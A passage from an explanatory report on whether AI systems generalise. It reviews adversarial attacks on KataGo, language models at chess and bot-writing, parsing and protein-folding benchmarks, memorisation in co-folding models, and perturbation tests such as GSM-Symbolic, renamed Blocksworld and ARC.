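| More training on ring positions | A larger, oblong ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 42% |
| Transformer network | A ring on a crowded board | 78% |

The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design alone did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

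They also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the attacker uses the rule against repeating positions to revive a dead group. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but it won less often against deeper search. Pelrine learned this trick too, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

In August 2026 AI Sensei, which offers computer analysis of Go games, adopted KataGo's new transformer networks and reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, which is not where the weakness was. The earlier transformer lost 78% of games, which is a reason to doubt that the new architecture alone removes the weakness.

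Chollet's criticism of patching, discussed in the first section, depends on whether correcting one failure also corrects similar ones. For KataGo, it mostly did not. To a human player the rings differ only slightly, and an amateur who understands the danger can defend against all of them. Programs trained to defend against the rings learned to handle the ones in their training but failed on the next variation.

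The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because a computer cannot play millions of games against a human to search for weaknesses. People may have comparable blind spots that no one has found. But the attack does not depend on an obscure sequence of moves. With the transformer network using 512 visits, the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it, despite never having encountered that network before.

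Repeated patching did make some attacks require more computing power. One attacker won 81% of games against the program after its nine rounds of patching when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Demski's endless retries could therefore work in Go, but only if developers can find failures faster than their opponents.

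### Language models at the board

A language model can discuss poetry and also play chess, so it is closer to the program Hofstadter imagined than Deep Blue was, but it plays chess much worse than a specialised program. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held the first Game Arena tournament, in which eight general-purpose models played chess without an engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Kimi K2 lost in the first round because it repeatedly failed to find legal moves. In February 2026 Kaggle added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings. Those ratings compare the models only with each other, so they do not show how close any of them is to the chess engine Stockfish.

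Adding an engine can make a language model look much stronger. In October 2026 Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen at Princeton released Queen, a model that chooses chess moves and explains them in words. It contains a network taken from Leela, which reads the board, and a small language model, which turns the network's output into moves and reasons. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives these ratings:

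| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Queen without Leela's network | 514 |

Without the specialised network, Leela, the language model lost all 32 of its games, which shows that Queen's strength comes from the network. The language model's rating of 514 does not measure how well one trained to play alone could do, because the researchers had built it to rely on Leela. A user who saw only Queen's moves and fluent explanations could easily credit the language model with an understanding of chess that the network supplies.

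#### Changed boards and starting positions

Researchers can test for a general grasp of a game by changing features that should not affect the answer. Mirroring a Go problem, or swapping the colours of the stones and the player to move, changes only the coordinates of the correct solution. *TsuGO* (2026), which tests whether language models can determine if Go groups will live or die, includes 300 problems with such changes. It measures accuracy and consistency separately, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version, or get many versions right but answer inconsistently across them. KataGo's move suggestions do not need such a test, since by default it averages them over the symmetries of the board.

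*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested whether language models give consistent ratings to chess positions that a correct judge would treat as equivalent. Every model often gave ratings that differed by more than 300 *centipawns*. That is three pawns, about the value of a knight or bishop, and usually enough to decide a game between good players. On four of the kinds of change tested, the models that agreed best with Stockfish were also generally the most consistent, except for the order of the top two. Chess skill and a more general grasp of the position therefore seemed to improve together, although even the best models were unreliable.

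Shuffled starting positions make a harder test because memorised openings no longer help. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 became much worse at judging whether opening moves were legal when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. A specialised network did better in 2025, when Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár trained a transformer on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. It followed the rules and adapted its strategy to some extent, but played worse than programs that search. This suggests that its skill at choosing good moves transferred only partly, even though its knowledge of how the pieces move still applied.

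#### Writing programs that play

A language model can write a program to play a game instead of playing it itself. In this route from accumulation to generality, a system produces special cases as it needs them. VibeFive is an entry in Gomocup (2026), a tournament for programs that play five-in-a-row. It uses alpha-beta pruning and a traditional table for scoring positions. Its developer, Lu-Chuan Liu, had language models revise the algorithm and tune its settings, and also made changes by hand.

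*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) tested models on this kind of work with the strategy game StarCraft. Each model had an hour to write a program in C++ to play the game. It could run practice games against programs written by people, read summaries of those games, and revise its code. Ten models made five attempts each, and the 50 resulting programs played one another, as well as nine competitive programs by human developers and three simple demonstration programs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first among the models, and those two and GPT-6 Sol were clearly ahead of the others.

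The finished programs are as narrow as Deep Blue. Each plays one of StarCraft's three factions against an opponent using the same faction, and McPheeters tested them on three maps. The language models that wrote them can also write programs for other games, so any generality is in the models. StarCraft is a weak test of that generality because the models may have learned from the strategies and programs people have published for the game over many years. A game invented after a model's training would better test whether the model can write a good player without such examples.

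## Parsing sentences and predicting protein structures

Many AI systems have to produce answers whose parts depend on one another, which researchers call *structured prediction*. Two of its best-studied forms are parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. In both, a system can get the common parts of an answer right and the rare parts wrong, and an average score mostly reflects the common parts.

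Take the sentence "Investors sold shares in Boeing on Friday". A parser divides it into phrases nested inside one another, which together form a *parse tree*:

- sentence: Investors sold shares in Boeing on Friday
  - noun phrase: Investors
  - verb phrase: sold shares in Boeing on Friday
    - noun phrase: shares in Boeing
      - noun phrase: shares
      - prepositional phrase: in Boeing
        - noun phrase: Boeing
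    - prepositional phrase: on Friday
      - noun phrase: Friday

Suppose a parser takes "on Friday" to describe the shares instead of the sale. It then produces the phrase "shares in Boeing on Friday" where the correct tree has "shares in Boeing", and gets the other eight phrases right. The usual score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the correct phrases that it found:

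F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are both 8/9 here, so the parser scores 89 out of 100 while misunderstanding the only difficult part of the sentence.

### The Wall Street Journal test

Mitchell Marcus, Beatrice Santorini and Mary Ann Marcinkiewicz published the Penn Treebank in 1993. It includes about a million words from the Wall Street Journal with hand-checked parse trees. For the next quarter of a century, researchers trained parsers on the same 40,000 or so sentences and tested them on the same 2,400:

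| Parser | Main idea | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple treebank grammar | Count how often each grammar rule occurs | about 73 |
| Magerman, 1995 | Let decision trees choose each step | 84 |
| Collins, 1997 | Track the main word of each phrase | 88 |
| Charniak, 2000 | Combine more kinds of context | 89.5 |
| Charniak and Johnson, 2005 | Propose 50 trees, then choose among them | 91.0 |
| McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006 | Also train on the parser's own trees for unlabelled news | 92.1 |
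| Kitaev and Klein, 2018 | Use a transformer network | 93.6 |
| The same parser with pretrained ELMo | Add a network that had already learned from plain text | 95.1 |
| Kitaev, Cao and Klein, 2019 | Use the pretrained network BERT | 95.6 |

Researchers chose most of the early improvements by studying grammar and the parsers' mistakes, but later improvements relied on more general methods. In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues took a network designed for machine translation and trained it to "translate" a sentence into a string of brackets. With no built-in grammar, it scored 88.3 after training on the treebank alone and 92.1 after training on millions of sentences labelled by older parsers. Hand-chosen features had become unnecessary, much as Stockfish's hand-written scoring rules did, although the network's higher score still depended on the older parsers' labels.

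In 2012 Jonathan Kummerfeld and colleagues examined which mistakes remained. Their program repaired each wrong tree step by step and sorted the repairs by type. Misplaced prepositional phrases, like "on Friday" in the example, caused the most wrong phrases, averaging about 0.6 per sentence for the parser least prone to this mistake and 1.1 for the most prone. Misplaced clauses were another large source of error, and parsers also made mistakes with the scope of "and". Getting these right often depends on what the sentence means, and word order alone gives little help.

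#### Parsing other kinds of text

The Journal's reporters write in a fairly uniform style, so a parser trained on their articles can learn habits that are of little use elsewhere. Daniel Gildea found in 2001 that a parser trained on the Journal scored about 86 on it but only about 81 on the Brown corpus, a collection of fiction, essays and other prose. Deleting everything the parser had learned about particular pairs of words lowered its score by less than a point on the Journal and by practically nothing on Brown, so the word pairs were special cases that helped only on the text they came from.

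Neural parsers might have escaped this problem. Daniel Fried, Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein tested that in 2019 by training parsers on the Journal and giving them other text without further training:

| Parser | Journal | Brown corpus | Biomedical abstracts | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley parser (grammar-based) | 90.1 | 84.6 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Neural parser without pretraining | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |

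The neural parser is better on every kind of text, so its advantage cannot come only from tricks specific to the Journal. But it still loses 11.1 points between the Journal and unfamiliar web text, almost as many as the older parser's 12.7, and its error rate grows slightly more (2.6-fold against 2.3-fold). Adding a pretrained network raised scores on all the texts, but the relative gain was no larger on the unfamiliar ones.

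Pretraining also made parsers less necessary. Engineers once built them into systems for translation or question answering, but large language models do those jobs without an explicit parse tree. This does not automatically make the models good at parsing. When Xuefeng Bai and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, both did much worse than trained parsers, even when given a few examples. Those models are now several generations old. Researchers have given the models of 2026 a harder structured-prediction task, protein folding, which specialised systems already did very well.

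### The protein-folding contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested predictions of these shapes every two years. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, or are about to determine. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequence and cannot look up the shape.

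For most of its history, CASP sorted targets by whether the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, contained a related protein similar enough to be useful. If it did, a competitor could use that protein's shape as a *template* and adjust it. CASP classed targets without a template as *free modelling*. This division separates targets that a system could handle by adapting a stored example from those it could not.

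The main score, GDT_TS, measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. Scorers lay the predicted structure over the true one and average the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 83.75. Predictions that score above about 90 are comparable in accuracy to laboratory measurements.

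For about a decade before 2018, the best median scores in free modelling stayed around 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised the figure to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in free modelling, which narrowed the gap between covered and new cases to a few points.

By CASP's definition of a new case, this is some of the strongest evidence for convergence in any field. But a protein with no relative in the archive may still have thousands of relatives whose sequences biologists know. AlphaFold 2 lines these sequences up in a *multiple sequence alignment* and uses positions that change together as clues to the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding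 methods*, attribute AlphaFold 2's success on proteins with no relatives in the archive to this evolutionary record, and note that it does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack one. AlphaFold 2 had learned a procedure that works on new shapes when related sequences provide these clues.

#### What remained difficult after 2020

Predicting the structures of single proteins was nearly a solved problem in the 2024 contest. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that competitors missed none of the target folds. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think scores have stopped rising mainly because laboratory measurements are uncertain. The best prediction scored below 90 in 21 cases, and 18 of these came from targets with at least 500 amino acids.

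Predictions improved much less for other molecules. Almost all RNA predictions made without a related structure as a template were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Competitors also struggled to predict how antibodies attach to their targets. An antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history, so they lack the paired changes that help AlphaFold elsewhere.

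The organisers built the 2026 contest around such weaknesses, with categories that include antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA, proteins with several shapes, and proteins with little evolutionary information (CASP, 2026). Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidates. A team can place first even if every competitor is inaccurate on the hardest targets, so these results don't establish whether the old weaknesses have gone.

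### Proteins that switch folds

Researchers disagree about what AlphaFold learned. Some think it combines evolutionary clues with a learned *energy function*, an approximate rule for which shapes are physically stable. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* proposes instead that AlphaFold recognises patterns relating sequences to structures in its training data.

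Fold-switching proteins offer a way to test this, because the same chain can take two quite different shapes, for instance when conditions in the cell change. A system with a good energy function should find both shapes, while one that retrieves structures from its training data should tend to find whichever shape appeared there.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 models with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. Together, these models captured fold switching in 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data. The researchers then generated a similar number of models for seven fold switchers outside the training data and got only one right. However, seven proteins is a very small sample. If the true success rate outside the training data were also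 35%, one success or none would still occur 23% of the time.

A second experiment strengthens the case for memorisation. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on fewer structures, on eight fold switchers whose second shape AlphaFold 2 had predicted. CFold's training data contained only one of those second shapes. It made thousands of attempts per protein but predicted only one of the seven missing shapes accurately and with high confidence, so removing the examples removed most of the ability. The published version's title is slightly more cautious, referring to "some" fold-switched conformations.

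According to the 2025 review *Fold-switching proteins*, models miss the second shape even when the alignment clearly contains evolutionary evidence for it. Missing evidence therefore does not fully explain the failures. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* finds that deep learning models, including those released since AlphaFold 2, still tend to predict a single shape. AlphaFold's ability to predict an unfamiliar protein's structure did not amount to a general ability to predict how proteins move.

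### Fitting drugs into proteins

Many medicines are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a *ligand* and call its position and shape in the pocket its *pose*. AlphaFold 3 and similar *co-folding* models predict the structures of the protein and the ligand together. Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to test how much these models depend on poses in their training data.

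The benchmark contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems published after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for four leading models. The researchers searched the archive from before that date for the system most similar to each one. They scored similarity by multiplying how much of the protein pocket the two systems share by how well the ligands overlap in volume and chemical features. Scores range from near zero, when the pocket or the pose is new, to 100 for a near-copy. A prediction counts as a success if the ligand is within 2 ångströms of its true position on average and its contacts with the protein are also accurate.

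AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 all became more accurate as similarity to the training data rose, and AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate than the others. The models usually found the right pocket, and the protein often resembled one in the training data. They had the most difficulty placing a ligand in a new pose inside a pocket like those in the training data.

To check whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program, which uses physics-based scores to search for a good fit, did about equally well at every level of similarity. A much cruder method copied the pose from the nearest training example and adjusted it slightly. It came close to AlphaFold 3 on the familiar cases, especially when the researchers scored only the ligand's position.

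The models did better with common ligands such as nucleotides, whose relatives appear in the archive in many different proteins. These ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity. Training on a molecule in many settings may teach a model to handle it in a new one. That would be closer to a general skill than recalling a single pose, but few drug-like molecules have that many examples.

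#### Altering the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the protein and watched whether the prediction changed with it. Their first case was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced all the amino acids that touch ATP in three ways:

| Change | Intended physical effect |
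|---|---|
| Replace each with glycine, the smallest amino acid | Remove the side chains that held ATP in place |
| Replace each with phenylalanine, which is bulky | Fill the pocket so that ATP no longer fits |
| Replace each with a chemically dissimilar amino acid | Change the pocket's shape and chemistry |

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all kept ATP in its usual position after the glycine change. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, some models moved the ATP, but two left it entirely inside. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, the researchers repeated the test with a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 bound to a drug-like inhibitor. Three of the four models again left the inhibitor almost where it had been.

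They then applied the changes to 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% matched the true pose when the protein was intact. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still placed the ligand in the original pose.

Nobody measured where these ligands would go, so the correct answers are inferred from chemical reasoning. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, because they cannot answer that it does not bind. These objections apply mostly to the glycine change, which leaves room for the ligand. Overlapping atoms are still errors, and so is high confidence in a pose whose supporting contacts are gone.

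The models did respond to some chemistry. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first addition, while AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually. The models seem somewhat sensitive to chemistry but strongly biased towards familiar binding sites.

#### The developers' responses

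AlphaFold 3's developers had acknowledged some of these problems in their 2024 paper, which listed overlapping atoms, molecules with the wrong handedness, and a tendency to predict one static shape. But according to Škrinjar and colleagues, only Protenix's developers listed memorisation as an expected limitation.

Boltz-1x, a revised version of Boltz-1, steers its predictions away from physically impossible arrangements. This removed most of those errors but did not make the model more accurate on unfamiliar poses, so a prediction can be physically possible and still be wrong. In February 2026, however, Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced that its drug-design system IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark designed to test generalisation to difficult protein–ligand structures. The convergence hypothesis predicts such gains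 on cases far from the training data.

### Plotting accuracy against training similarity

The approach behind Runs N' Poses works wherever researchers can search a system's training data:

1. For each test problem, find the nearest training example and measure how similar it is.
2. Group the problems by similarity and plot the success rate of each group.
3. Run a method that did not learn from those examples on the same problems, to check that the unfamiliar ones are not simply harder.
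4. Repeat the plot for the next version of the system.

A steep slope means that success depends on having seen something similar. A flat line at a high level means that the system handles unfamiliar problems about as well as familiar ones, while a flat line at a low level means only that it does badly on both.

Published figures show roughly how AlphaFold 3's success rate falls as complexes become less similar to its training data. Masters and colleagues cite a success rate of about 81% on PoseBusters, an older benchmark in which Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of complexes have a similarity above 50. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested 90 ligands from Runs N' Poses with similarities below 20, and AlphaFold 3 got 26 of them right, or 29%.

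If AlphaFold 3 also gets 29% of the unfamiliar PoseBusters complexes right, its success rate on the familiar ones must be

(81 − 0.13 × 29) / 0.87 ≈ 89%

If the two groups have typical similarities of 75 and 10, the slope is (89 − 29)/(75 − 10), or about 0.9 percentage points of success for each point of similarity. The true slope is probably somewhat lower, because Runs N' Poses defines success more strictly. The 89% figure for familiar complexes would fall only to 86% even if AlphaFold 3 got half of the unfamiliar ones right. A model can therefore score 81% on a benchmark made up mostly of familiar cases while failing on most unfamiliar ones.

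Physical validity, by comparison, is nearly constant across similarity levels. Among the four models' successful predictions, 67.2% passed every validity check when similarity was below 50 and 72.2% when it was above. The slope is 0.1 percentage points per point of similarity, and it could be zero given the stated uncertainties of about seven points on each figure. The models' ability to produce physically valid molecular shapes seems to be more general than their ability to choose the right pose.

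The fourth step shows what kind of progress a new version has made. Boltz-2's developers trained it on structures published up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. More test cases then had a close relative in the training data, but success at any given level of similarity did not noticeably improve. The accumulation hypothesis predicts this pattern, whereas convergence would raise success on unfamiliar cases. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, the newer models ESMFold2 and OpenDDE got 25 and 14 of the 90 unfamiliar ligands right, so neither improved on AlphaFold 3 there. An addition called SoupFold raised OpenDDE's total to 22.

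#### Choosing the measure of similarity

The wrong measure of similarity can hide a decline in accuracy as test cases become less like the training data. AlphaFold 3's developers checked for overlap with the training data by comparing protein sequences and ligands' chemical make-up. Škrinjar and colleagues found test cases that looked new by either measure but had nearly the same binding pocket and ligand pose as a training example.

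The best measure also depends on the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, rather than where. Accuracy depended on how familiar the protein's family was and did not rise with ligand similarity. A researcher who plotted accuracy only against ligand similarity would have seen no trend and might have concluded that the model generalised well.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) suggests scoring each predicted pose by its resemblance to training examples, whereas Runs N' Poses assigns one score to the true pose. Scoring each prediction can show whether a model's output shifts towards a memorized pose even when it counts as correct.

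### Language models that fold proteins

By late 2026, people were debating whether general-purpose language models could replace specialised protein systems. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave 12 coding agents the protein targets from the 2024 CASP contest and a time limit, and barred them from using specialised neural networks. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 when it could not. The lower score is close to what two unrelated structures can reach by chance.

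With the databases, the agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close template. On targets where a search found no template, they scored less than half of what AlphaFold 3 did. CASP used to divide its targets in the same way. The agents could find and adapt a known structure, which is a useful general skill, but on new shapes they were far behind a system trained for the task.

Even that performance may have depended on training on protein sequences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% when Tu shuffled the sequences. GPT and Gemini models did barely better on the real sequences than on the shuffled ones. The latest Claude models also did better on protein families with more known members, as one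 would expect if they had trained on protein databases.

Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that these models rely on memory. The collapse in the agents' performance without databases shows that they could not work out most structures from first principles. But Tu found that the latest Claude models could also predict the structures of 56 proteins that became public only in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no close relative among earlier proteins. Simple recall does not explain this result, so the models must have learned patterns that extend to new members of a family, as specialised protein models do.

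Two teams deliberately trained language models to fold proteins, with different side effects. *Calpha* (2026) connected the language model Qwen3.5-9B to an existing network that produces structures. After the protein training, the model's score on 350 general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or 25 fewer correct answers. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system with limited resources loses some of its other skills with each one it adds.

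Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, found a benefit instead. Their chat model learned to fold proteins about as accurately as SimpleFold, a dedicated system, and predicted what proteins do better than earlier systems. When they altered the model's internal representation of a folded protein, its description of the protein's function changed too, so the model was using its folding skill to help describe function. This is transfer between closely related skills, since a protein's shape largely determines its function.

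## Controlled tests of language models on changed and combined problems

Škrinjar's team could measure how close each test protein was to AlphaFold 3's training data because those data came from a public archive. Outsiders cannot make the same measurement for most language models because AI companies keep most of the training data secret. Instead, researchers take a kind of problem that a model solves and change one thing, such as the names, the rules, the length or the number of skills required. If the model's score falls, its earlier success probably depended on something specific to the original version.

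Scores on changed problems can overstate or understate a model's general capability. A model may do well because its developers trained it on similar problems, which outsiders usually cannot check. It may do badly because it misread the input, or because the testers didn't allow it a long enough answer.

### Changed wording and changed rules

GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, was a standard test of mathematical reasoning until the best models could solve nearly all of it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of its problems into templates and filled in each template 50 times with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was tiny for the best models. GPT-4o solved 95% of the original 100 problems and 94.9% of the new versions. Desi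 Ivanova and colleagues replied that the drop could be due to chance for most of the models, and that the new versions tended to use larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder for people too.

Mirzadeh's team also added a remark to each problem that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the remark mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%, and the score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Children make this mistake too, since a teacher who mentions a number usually expects them to use it. The researchers did not give people the same problems for comparison. The best models of 2024 evidently had a procedure that worked for any names and numbers, but it seems to have included using every number in the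 question. That does no harm on ordinary school problems, just as KataGo's way of counting liberties did no harm until an opponent formed a ring of stones.

In a 2023 study, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the usual rules of 11 tasks, including the chess test with swapped knights and bishops. In one task, GPT-4 had to add two-digit numbers in base nine, where 35 + 28 is 64 because a column carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base ten and much less accurate in base nine, although the method is the same. To check whether it understood the new rule, the researchers also asked easy questions that depended on it, such as which number comes after 28 (in base nine, 30). GPT-4 answered most of these correctly. It also did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, so its skills depended only partly on the usual rules.

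A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell which ability a model lacks. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT models became much worse at completing patterns of letters when the alphabet was scrambled, while people did about as well as before. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the puzzles also require counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which GPT-4 did badly. When they let GPT-4 run code to do the counting, it solved about as many puzzles as people did, which indicates that its difficulty was with counting rather than with the analogies.

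#### Planning with renamed actions

Planning puzzles allow an even cleaner change. In Blocksworld, a player rearranges stacks of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues kept the puzzle's logic but replaced its vocabulary with unrelated words. A conventional planning program treats the two versions identically, since it ignores what the words mean. Language models in 2024 did not:

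| Model | Ordinary Blocksworld | Renamed version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the older type | 62.6% | under 5% |
| o1-preview, a reasoning model | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The older models' near-total failure was among the best evidence for the accumulation hypothesis at the time. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 blog post, used it to argue that language models might lack general reasoning altogether. A footnote to the post said the test was flawed because the new words clash with ordinary English, so that one object can "feast" another. It added that a second version, made of random strings, would baffle most people too. After o1-preview's results appeared, the post's author added a note calling them significant evidence that language models are capable of general reasoning.

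In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer language models on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Renaming still lowered every language model's score, but by less than earlier studies had found. This result lies between the zero score expected of a model that had only memorised solutions and the unchanged score expected of one that reasoned purely from the stated rules.

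### Making the puzzle longer

Researchers can also keep a puzzle's rules the same and make its solution longer, as Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

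On the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary language models, and sometimes did worse. They did better on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not noticeably increase the length at which they failed.

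Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, with Anthropic's Claude listed as co-author. It made three main objections:

- Writing out every move for a large tower exceeds a model's output limit, and some models said they were stopping for that reason.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not doing so.
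- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote it correctly.

Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mathematical errors, but its point about the impossible puzzles was right. Its point about output limits explains less, because the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens that the researchers allowed are enough to list the solution for 12. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments later in 2025, asking for only a few moves at a time. The models still began to fail at around eight discs, but they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

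Ordinary carelessness could account for much of the collapse. Suppose a model knows the procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is the same in every row, yet its success rate drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero. A sudden collapse therefore does not show that the model lacked a general procedure, because it may have had one that it could not carry out reliably for long.

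Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested that explanation in late 2025. They split the 20-disc puzzle into its 1,048,575 single moves and asked a small language model for each move separately, repeating each question until one answer was three votes ahead. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and all wrong replies agree, the wrong answer wins about one vote in a billion. The system made every move correctly. But its designers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result is evidence of reliability but doesn't show whether the model could have found the strategy.

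One of Apple's results still favours the accumulation hypothesis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of that river crossing. Lawsen replied that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty, because the tower can be solved by repeating one simple rule, while the crossing requires a search among many possible moves. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the less familiar puzzle also required the harder search.

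### Being right every time

If unreliability is the main problem, a model should sometimes fail on questions it can usually answer. Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

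Some rough arithmetic shows what those two figures imply. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, its consistent score would be 97%. Instead, it went wrong at least once on 14% of them. An overall error rate of 3%, spread over that 14%, means that the model failed about one try in five on roughly one question in seven. (The true rate is higher if the variants were harder than the originals.)

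A lookup table either contains an answer or does not, so it would get the same question right every time or wrong every time. Errors on only some attempts look more like the result of a procedure that sometimes fails. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in this exam, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. A model that misreads a picture can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong, and someone looking only at the total score would count that as a failure to generalise.

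### Puzzles with rules nobody has seen

When a test changes a familiar problem, it remains unclear how much a model's answer depends on the original. Chollet designed the ARC tests to avoid this by giving every puzzle its own rule. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only notions that small children have, such as objects, symmetry and counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

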